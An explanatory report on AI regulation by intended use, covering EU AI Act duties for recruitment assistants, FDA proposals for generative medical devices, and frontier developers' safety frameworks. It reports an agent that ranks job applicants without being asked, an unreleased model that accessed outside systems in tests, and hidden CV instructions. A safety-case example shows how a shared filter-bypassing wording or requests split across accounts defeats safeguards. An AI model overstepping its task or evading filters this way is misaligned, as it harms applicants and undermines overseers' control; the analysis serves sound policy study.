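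The Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, or by changing the threshold as algorithms improve. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. For models below the threshold, though, someone has to judge capabilities directly, which brings back the problems with benchmarks.

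Pretraining loss is another measure that needs no declared use. It measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on it and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted drawbacks. The loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would miss skills a model gains there.

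### An assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer subscribes to a general-purpose AI assistant, uploads 300 applications for shop manager, and asks for the best 20. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, even if a recruiter checks the list. Who has to validate the ranking depends on how the supplier has described the assistant.

Under the European Commission's draft interpretation, an assistant has a high-risk purpose if its supplier presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The supplier is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the retailer is only its deployer. The exclusion must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the supplier's materials, so forbidding use in recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or marketing promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this effectively creates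 a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar because many suppliers mention recruitment in their marketing.

If the supplier has consistently excluded recruitment, the assistant is not high-risk when the retailer buys it. Article 25(1)(c) applies to anyone who modifies the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk. Here the retailer does this and so becomes the provider.

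| | Supplier marketed the assistant for any task | Supplier consistently excluded recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the ranking system | Supplier | Retailer |
| Supplier's part | Validate and monitor the ranking of applicants | No duty to validate the ranking |
| Retailer's part | Follow the instructions, assign competent reviewers, check the data it supplies, monitor the system, inform applicants | All of these, and validate the ranking as well |

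In both cases, the developer of the underlying model must still follow the rules for models, but those rules do not require it to test how well the model ranks shop managers.

#### What the provider would test

The provider now has a use it can describe and test. It could compare the assistant's shortlists with those of experienced recruiters and check whether applicants can raise their rank by hiding instructions in a CV.

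It could also test for discrimination with 400 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. Suppose both versions get the same result in 368 pairs, only the man's version makes the shortlist in 24, and only the woman's does in 8. If names had no effect, the 32 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The provider would therefore have good evidence of bias.

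Checking whether the assistant picks the best candidates is harder, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Banks have the same problem with borrowers they turn down.

#### If the terms forbid the use

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus, specifies how the original provider must help a new one. The original provider must make technical documentation available, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. It does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

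A retailer that ignores a clear and consistent ban therefore takes on all the provider's duties and loses its right to the supplier's help. It might rely on a separate rule that requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. That rule has no exception for a ban, but a supplier that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign. Without technical access, the retailer can still test the assistant's answers, but it may not be able to complete the documentation that the Act requires.

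It is also unclear whether using an assistant for something new is enough to modify its intended purpose, since the Act defines that purpose by what the provider specifies. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) treats use for a high-risk purpose as enough. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but until they appear, a firm cannot be sure of the legal consequences if one recruiter uploads CVs without telling anyone.

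### An agent that starts ranking on its own

Now suppose the retailer gives an agent access to its recruitment inbox and its managers' calendars, and asks it to arrange interviews. There are 300 applicants and 20 interview slots. The agent ranks the applicants and invites the top 20, although nobody asked for a ranking.

In the European Commission's examples, a tool that schedules interviews is exempt because it does not contribute to selection, whereas this agent does. The Commission also says regulators should assess linked AI components, including agents that coordinate their actions, as one system. A developer could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a ranking tool into several harmless-looking agents. But this applies only if the linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. If a system's intended purpose does not include a use in Annex III, the Commission says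 it "cannot be classified as high-risk" under that list. Read literally, this excludes an agent sold only for scheduling, even when it ranks people.

The agent might still be high-risk if its supplier marketed it for office work in general, since the draft guidelines take account of whether a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. And if the retailer notices the ranking but lets the agent carry on, it can hardly claim that nobody chose this use.

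The Digital Omnibus lists agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes that describe which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to examine. The code creates no duties for those who supply or use agents.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that they became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their availability, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

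The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement includes Article 25, so a retailer that ranks applicants with a general assistant today does not become a provider. A private employer could stay outside the rules for longer, which will cover systems already on the market only after a significant design change.

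The guidelines on classification remain a draft and will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Do the two sets of rules leave a gap?

The high-risk rules require someone to validate each declared high-risk use, and the model rules require developers to look for systemic risks in the most capable models. An ordinary harm from an undeclared use can fall outside both sets of rules. For example, if one retailer uses a model to shortlist job applicants and the shortlist is biased, that is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The same bias at thousands of employers might count, since the definition covers large-scale effects on fundamental rights. But the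 risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so the bias may not qualify if a much weaker model can also rank CVs unfairly.

One reply is that the duty belongs with whoever chooses the use. DLA Piper reads the draft guidelines as largely confirming this for systems with many purposes. The retailer, unlike the supplier, knows the job and the applicants, so this division of work is sensible if the retailer realises that it has become a provider and has the skills to validate the system. Many small firms will meet neither condition, and in the agent's case nobody chose the use.

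The Commission's treatment of broad marketing puts more of the duty on suppliers. This is more practical than it first appears, because a supplier can go through the finite list of uses in Annex III even though it cannot list everything people will do with its assistant. Each entry is still very broad, and recruitment alone covers every occupation and EU language. Most suppliers will probably find it cheaper to exclude these uses throughout their materials, which would move the duty back to their customers.

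Other laws also protect the applicants. Equality law prohibits discriminatory hiring whatever tool the employer uses, and data protection law can require an impact assessment beforehand. Neither gives the retailer a right to the supplier's test results or to technical access.

Supervision could also narrow the gap. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises both the model and the system when one company provides both, with exceptions such as certain systems from financial institutions. The Office could therefore compare a developer's evaluations of its model with the developer's claims about its assistant. But if the retailer becomes the provider of the ranking system, a national authority supervises that system instead.

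The EU already has a rule that depends less on intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if producing such images is the system's intended purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider of a general image generator therefore has to guard against this use even if it never declared it as a purpose.

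A similar rule for recruitment would require suppliers to check whether their assistants rank real applicants on request, and then either block the ranking or validate it. It would also cover the scheduling agent if tests showed that it predictably ranks applicants when there are too few slots. But software can recognise an intimate image far more easily than it can tell a real shortlist from a training exercise with invented CVs, so a supplier that blocked rankings would also refuse some harmless requests.

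## Can a medical AI system be examined for competence, as clinicians are?

US law on medical devices, like the EU's AI Act, starts from the maker's intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless one of the Act's exclusions applies. A company can therefore sell a language model as a general assistant without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews devices, while another company that sells the same model for advice on chest pain is selling a device.

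The intended use also determines what the maker has to prove. Most devices that need FDA review go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Safety and effectiveness mean little until someone specifies a use. A thermometer that can be off by half a degree Celsius is accurate enough to spot a child's fever but not to detect ovulation, which raises body temperature by about that much or less.

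### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI.

The FDA's clearance of UpDoc, a diabetes app, as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025 complicates that answer. According to the law firm Steptoe, patients talk to the app by voice or text, and it guides them through insulin adjustments under a plan that their own doctor defines. Steptoe says a language model handles the conversation, but a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the dose. The spokesperson's statement is consistent with this clearance if the department counts only devices in which a generative model makes the medical decision. UpDoc accepts open-ended input, but its most consequential output, the dose, is bounded,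 so a reviewer can check each dose against the doctor's plan.

A device can contain a general model and still have a narrow use. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a tool, cleared in September, that uses a foundation model to detect and locate suspected abnormalities. Reviewers can compare the places it marks with those radiologists mark.

Software that writes the radiologist's report is harder to check. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a press release from late November, announced that the company's report-drafting software had received a status meant to speed up development and review. The status does not authorise the product. The FDA has also admitted generative products to its TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic,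 provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance. It changes no policy, sets no expectations for evidence, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

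The FDA acknowledges that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for representative testing (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2026). This is the problem of the missing operational profile. The FDA's suggested solution is modeled on how medicine assesses clinicians. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that nobody tests clinicians on every scenario they might meet, and nobody can do so for a device with open-ended inputs. The FDA would therefore test a device's competence, confirm it in clinical conditions, and keep checking it in use.

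### The two risk axes

How much evidence a device needs would depend on its position on two axes. The activity axis shows how independently the device acts, and has four levels:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for heart disease.
2. It directs an action, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes an action under a clinician's supervision.
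4. It acts fully autonomously.

The other axis shows how serious the consequences, from limited to severe, would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advising whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit ranks high, even though the device only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

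Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them whether to go to the emergency department, see a doctor or treat themselves at home. The assistant directs action, so it belongs on the second level. Adding "talk to your doctor" to each answer would not lower its level, because the FDA would judge the substance of the advice. The FDA would also consider how whole conversations are likely to develop, since a chat can start with general information and end with an instruction.

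The assistant is harder to place on the consequences axis because the same product will answer questions about poison ivy and chest pain. The bank in the earlier example had this problem when it rated its general assistant. Here the company has to use the most serious case, since it cannot choose which patients will write in. Limiting the assistant to skin complaints would help less than expected, because even the narrower product would have to recognise emergencies such as meningitis, which can cause a rash.

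The FDA is also considering whether to rate tools for patients as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to tell when an answer is wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and model developers, objected in its comment of 19 October. It argued that a tool that gathers information for a future appointment differs greatly from one that recommends changing a medicine today, even if patients use both. The distinction is fair, but it would not lower the symptom assistant's rating, since no professional reviews its advice before it reaches the patient.

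The Chamber broadly supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them, with worked examples, so that similar products don't end up in different places. It also worries that if requirements jump at a boundary, companies will design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA does not match regions of the grid to amounts of evidence or to the three risk classes in existing device law.

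### The benchmark stage

In the first stage, called benchmarking, testers run large numbers of cases without involving patients. The law firm Arnold &amp; Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists five competencies for every device and a further one, safe planning and execution of multi-step tasks, for agents. The FDA breaks these down into ten elements and would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. The symptom assistant might face tests like these:

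| Competency | What the FDA would probe | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | A woman has nausea and jaw pain but no chest pain, which can still be a heart attack |
| Analysis | Follow-up questions, premature conclusions, calculations | A user mentions only a headache, and the assistant should ask about fever and a stiff neck |
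| Safety behaviour | Recognising emergencies, staying in scope, admitting uncertainty | Crushing chest pain comes up in the sixth message, after five about heartburn |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion | Users with limited literacy explain the advice in their own words |
| Generalisability | Repeated runs, rewording, dialects, patient groups | The same case in ten wordings and several dialects |

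Testers would examine the whole product as patients will use it, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the language model inside. A model developer could file confidential information about its model with the FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

The FDA wants safety scores to cover both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients who consult the assistant have an emergency, and the assistant sends 95% of them to hospital, along with 10% of everyone else. It then misses 10 emergencies and sends 980 people unnecessarily, who make up 84% of all those it sends. A more cautious version that sent everyone would be useless, because it would send 9,800 people unnecessarily, but it would rank first if only missed emergencies were scored, because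 it would miss none.

The FDA would have makers set their methods and pass marks in advance, and would want graders, including any model used as a judge, to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. The agency is also considering letting independent organisations maintain the test sets. A common exam would let reviewers compare products, but once its questions became public, developers could train on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The FDA lists contamination, saturation and unrepresentative cases as problems with public benchmarks, so whoever runs the exam would have to keep writing new questions and keep them secret.

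### The clinical stage

A device that passes would go on to clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches of increasing rigour. A maker would not always need the most rigorous, a prospective study. How well each approach works depends on the device, and several are hard to apply to the symptom assistant.

*Retrospective evaluation* uses past data from real patients. The company could take transcripts from a nurse-run telephone line and compare the assistant's advice with what later happened to the callers. But those callers were answering the nurse's questions, so if the assistant would have asked something different, the transcript does not contain the answer.

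*Shadow deployment* runs the device in a live setting while hiding its output from the people giving care. A hospital can easily do this with a tool that reads X-rays. The symptom assistant could listen to nurses' calls and record what it would have advised, but again it could not ask the callers questions, and nobody would learn whether patients understood its advice.

*Standardised patients* are actors trained to present a particular illness, as in medical school exams. Testing with them lets the assistant hold its own conversations. But the actors know which illness they are portraying and have rehearsed the details, whereas a frightened person at home may leave out the most important symptom.

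In *clinician adjudication*, qualified clinicians judge how the device handled real cases. They could identify bad advice in a transcript, but they might not notice that the device failed to ask a question it should have asked.

A *prospective study* follows new patients. The company could randomly assign callers to the assistant or the nurse line, then record where they went for care and how they fared. A nurse would review the assistant's advice before anyone acted on it. Of the five approaches, only this one would show what patients do with the advice, so it best matches the company's claim.

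### A median clinician or an expert panel

Many of the assistant's answers will have no single correct version, so the FDA suggests comparing it with clinicians. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two options, a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". These set different pass marks, because half of all clinicians do worse than the median by definition, while a panel can correct its members' individual mistakes. The FDA also asks whether to use generalists or specialists, and whether to test the device alone or together with the clinician who will use it.

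An average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose doctors and the assistant each assess 400 cases, 40 of them emergencies. The median doctor gives the right advice in 340 cases and misses 2 emergencies, while the assistant gives the right advice in 352 cases but misses 6 emergencies. Most patients would prefer the doctor, who misses fewer emergencies, even though the assistant is right more often.

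With only 40 emergencies, though, the difference between 2 and 6 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need this many emergencies in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15-0.05)^2} \approx 137$$

If 2% of patients have an emergency, a prospective study would need nearly 7,000 patients per group, though fewer if the doctors and the assistant assess the same cases. The FDA acknowledges that such studies may lack conventional statistical power and asks how to set sample sizes.

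Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert at a law firm, raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Makers normally derive their pass marks from design inputs, the requirements they write down before building a device. Lenz criticises the FDA for not discussing how to write such requirements for a device with varied outputs, and argues that this question should come before those about risk and testing. The comparison with clinicians answers part of the objection, because the company could require its assistant to miss no more emergencies than an experienced triage nurse. But somebody still has to decide which cases to test both on, which again requires an operational profile.

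Lenz also notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification (checking a product against its written requirements) and validation, two steps device makers already follow.

### Does passing an exam predict good care?

Like a driving test, a medical exam can test just a few skills because people who have those skills usually have related ones too. It can also be short because it is one of many checks. Senior colleagues supervise US doctors with patients for years before they practise alone, so a weakness the exam missed has many chances to show.

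Models don't have that history. According to Digital Health Insights, an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US Medical Licensing Exam in 2023, but AI has not replaced human clinicians. The question is whether a model's exam score predicts how people fare when they use the model.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios, ten in all, and asked what might be wrong and what the person should do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told to use any source they liked. The results were very different when the models worked alone:

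| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group, and neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures. A symptom assistant could therefore do very well at the benchmarking stage and still not help patients. A company also should not treat tests in which a second language model plays the patient as clinical confirmation.

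The study is limited because its models date from 2024 and its participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill themselves. A newer model might get the missing details from users by asking better questions, but its maker would have to show that with real users, because a higher exam score would not establish it.

A model's performance on its own can be a poor guide to how much it helps users, even when they are professionals. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median diagnostic score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. These results support the FDA's idea of testing the clinician and the device as a team.

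In some ways, a medical AI system is easier to examine than a doctor. It can work through 50,000 cases overnight, and testers can repeat a case with a single detail changed to see whether the patient's age or accent alters the advice. A thorough exam can reveal many faults before they affect patients, but it is much weaker evidence about skills that nobody tested.

The Chamber of Commerce makes a similar point about the word "competency". It wants makers to demonstrate performance on specific tasks under a defined intended use, without implying that a system has general, human-like ability. Its example tasks include recognising when to escalate and responding appropriately as new information emerges. These are about as open-ended as the FDA's competencies, so renaming them would not make the tests much easier to write.

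### Licences and credentials

The FDA's comparison of medical AI with doctors comes from earlier work. According to Innolitics, the agency cites Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*, and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. As Lenz summarises it, the model the agency draws on includes training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

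An American medical licence lets a person practise medicine in general. Hospitals then decide which procedures each doctor may perform there, a process called privileging. The FDA's proposal is closer to privileging, because it would still assess each finished device for its own intended use. Licensing a language model itself would be a bigger change, because the licence would have to cover uses that nobody had tested.

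A licensing board can also stop a negligent doctor from practising, and that threat protects patients in situations the exam did not cover. The threat has no direct effect on software, so the pressure has to fall on the company that sells it. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how comparing an AI system with an average clinician would fit with liability for harm.

### Can monitoring replace some of the evidence?

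For devices already on sale, the FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. It also asks whether software agents could do some of the supervision. Repeating the benchmarks would reveal a change in the device, but not whether patients had started using it for something new.

The agency then asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for clients who would save money under this approach, has argued for it since 2024 and at one point proposed a 90/10 split between premarket and postmarket work. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of a device in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures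 nobody could have predicted.

Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how much harm the symptom assistant could do while the monitors are still collecting evidence. Mistakes about poison ivy would mean some extra itching, but missed emergencies would put patients in danger. By the rule of three, 60 emergencies without a miss would show that the assistant misses fewer than 5% of them, and 300 would show that it misses fewer than 1%. Suppose the FDA accepted the smaller study, and the assistant then handled 200 emergencies a week. In the worst case consistent with the evidence, it would miss 10 a week, compared with 2 if the FDA had required the larger study. If finding and fixing the fault took eight weeks, 80 patients would have received dangerous advice instead of 16.

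The company might also be slow to find out. A patient who stays at home with a heart attack may end up in a hospital that never tells the company, and the conversation in the company's log will have ended normally. Monitoring can make up for thin premarket evidence only if failures are found quickly and the harm is limited or reversible. The company would probably need access to hospital records for the symptom assistant, or need to have nurses check its advice at first.

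The idea has some precedent in existing guidance, which Lenz notes allows the FDA to authorise some devices while questions about their effectiveness remain, if later data can answer them. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this, and the new monitoring controls may need new legal powers. The FDA can already use predetermined change control plans, in which it approves certain changes in advance.

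### Who should do the checking?

More than 500 comments had arrived when RAPS published *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible once a device is in use. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

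The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. Under policies its members adopted in June 2026, AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. Taken literally, this would rule out the top level of the FDA's activity axis. It is also unclear whether the policies would allow the symptom assistant, since no physician sees its advice before the patient does.

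The same split appeared in more than 100 comments on an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices in general. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted no new requirements. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked for risk-based standards for vendors. Hospitals have a good case that they can't inspect a vendor's model, but the vendor can't see what happened to the patient. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well and that "that's not always happening".

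None of this will become a requirement soon. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency will probably make policy through individual clearances, as it did with UpDoc.

People can already get medical advice from general chatbots, which fall outside the FDA's oversight as long as their makers do not sell them for medical purposes. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory meeting in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used one for mental health. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots regardless of how companies market them. Under a rule based on intended use, the symptom assistant would have to pass both stages, while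 a general chatbot could give the same patient the same advice without passing either.

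## How do developers decide to release a model that has no single use?

A company that sells a general chatbot has to decide whether the model behind it is safe enough to release. The company cannot test the model for every use, because nobody can list them all. Leading developers therefore ask whether the model could cause severe harm in any use. They explain how they answer that question in frontier safety frameworks, company policies for managing the most serious risks from their most advanced models.

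The list of possible catastrophes is much shorter than the list of uses. If experts who try hard can't get useful help with a biological weapon from a model, customers are unlikely to get it either, whatever they use the model for. Developers can make this argument without an operational profile, but only while the model can't give that help. Once it can, they have to rely on safeguards, and how well those work depends on what people try.

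### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four:

1. *Known weapons.* The model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon.
2. *New weapons.* The model could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon that might do as much damage as COVID-19.
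3. *Sabotage.* An organisation relies on the model so heavily, and gives it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. For now, this mostly concerns models that AI companies use internally.
4. *Automated research.* The model could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. Anthropic currently tests this only for AI research.

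The fourth threshold is the most precise. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

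Developers check whether a model is below a threshold by giving it difficult questions and tasks, and by watching what people can do with its help. They have to draw out the model's full ability, because otherwise it would look safer than it is.

Banks and medical testers try to set pass marks in advance, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument instead. It gave up fixed tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too strict. Without fixed tests, the company can improve its testing more easily, but outsiders have a harder time telling whether it has changed the threshold.

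Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer needs safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous content), exempts only trusted users from them, and rewards people who find ways past them. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. Developers usually describe their tests in a system card published with the model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its public models and explains whether it thinks their benefits justify the risks.

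### Three frameworks compared

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards.

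| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
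| What would stop a release | A decision that the risks are not justified, or a delay promised for certain competitive situations | High capability without sufficient safeguards; at the Critical level, development needs them too | No approved safety case for a critical capability the model has reached |

A company may set a threshold for an ability that another company does not. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion from the framework to other policies, whereas Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks but applies cybersecurity safeguards to its models.

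The companies also leave themselves room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The company has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest changes to that framework as welcome but its new governance section as thin.

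OpenAI had to apply its top level in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that within two weeks OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards and prepare a new version of the framework. An unreleased model had also accessed outside systems during internal tests, so the threshold may not have been the only reason for the pause. OpenAI has since released Astra to the public.

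### Anthropic drops its unilateral pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments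 "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and a competitor at that level lacks strong safety measures. If Anthropic then justifies a release largely by the risks that competitors already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report.

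Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers saw the change as a broken commitment. GovAI is more sympathetic, and prefers an honest policy to a commitment that the company would not keep. Both views are reasonable. Outsiders could use the old rule to predict what would follow from a test result, but only if they could trust Anthropic to obey it at great commercial cost.

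Anthropic can also pause without a rule that requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when the pause ends.

### A short safety case

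Google DeepMind's governance body has to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough in its setting, before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Suppose a developer has a model that could help an amateur make a known biological weapon, and wants to offer it as a public chat service. A very short case might look like this:

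| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Offering this chat service for six months will not significantly raise the risk of a biological attack by an amateur | The three sub-claims below |
| Sub-claim 1 | Filters stop at least 90% of dangerous requests | They stopped 4,600 of 5,000 test requests |
| Sub-claim 2 | Staff ban persistent attackers before they learn enough | Staff closed 48 of 50 test accounts within a day |
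| Sub-claim 3 | Outsiders cannot steal the model and run it without filters | Hired specialists tried for three months and failed |
| Assumption about use | Attackers work alone, from one account, with methods like the testers' | None yet |

Suppose the amateur needs ten dangerous answers. If each request independently has a 10% chance of getting past the filters, the chance that all ten succeed on the first attempt is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If somebody then posts a wording that gets past the filters 90% of the time, the chance rises to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The risk changed even though the test results were accurate, because attackers no longer behave like the testers.

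Ordinary customers can break the assumption too. A customer might build a research agent that runs on the model, divides a long project into small requests and sends them through many accounts. Each request could look harmless, and the drills with single accounts would give little evidence of whether staff could spot a dangerous project split up this way.

The developer can narrow the claim, for instance by forbidding automated access, and reopen the case when the assumption fails. Writing the assumption down makes this easier and shows reviewers which part of the case lacks evidence.

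Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment in a similar way. One of the argument's eight main claims is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the company has thought of the important routes to catastrophe. Where a bank approving a loan model relies on a complete list of uses, Anthropic relies on a sufficiently complete list of these routes, which is shorter but also can't be proven complete.

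Anthropic also claims that unknown, severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of the actual training, and tests of the models' behaviour. It separately considers misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Open-ended use makes such misalignment harder to find, because customers will create contexts that no tester tried.

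### The release of Claude Mythos 5.2

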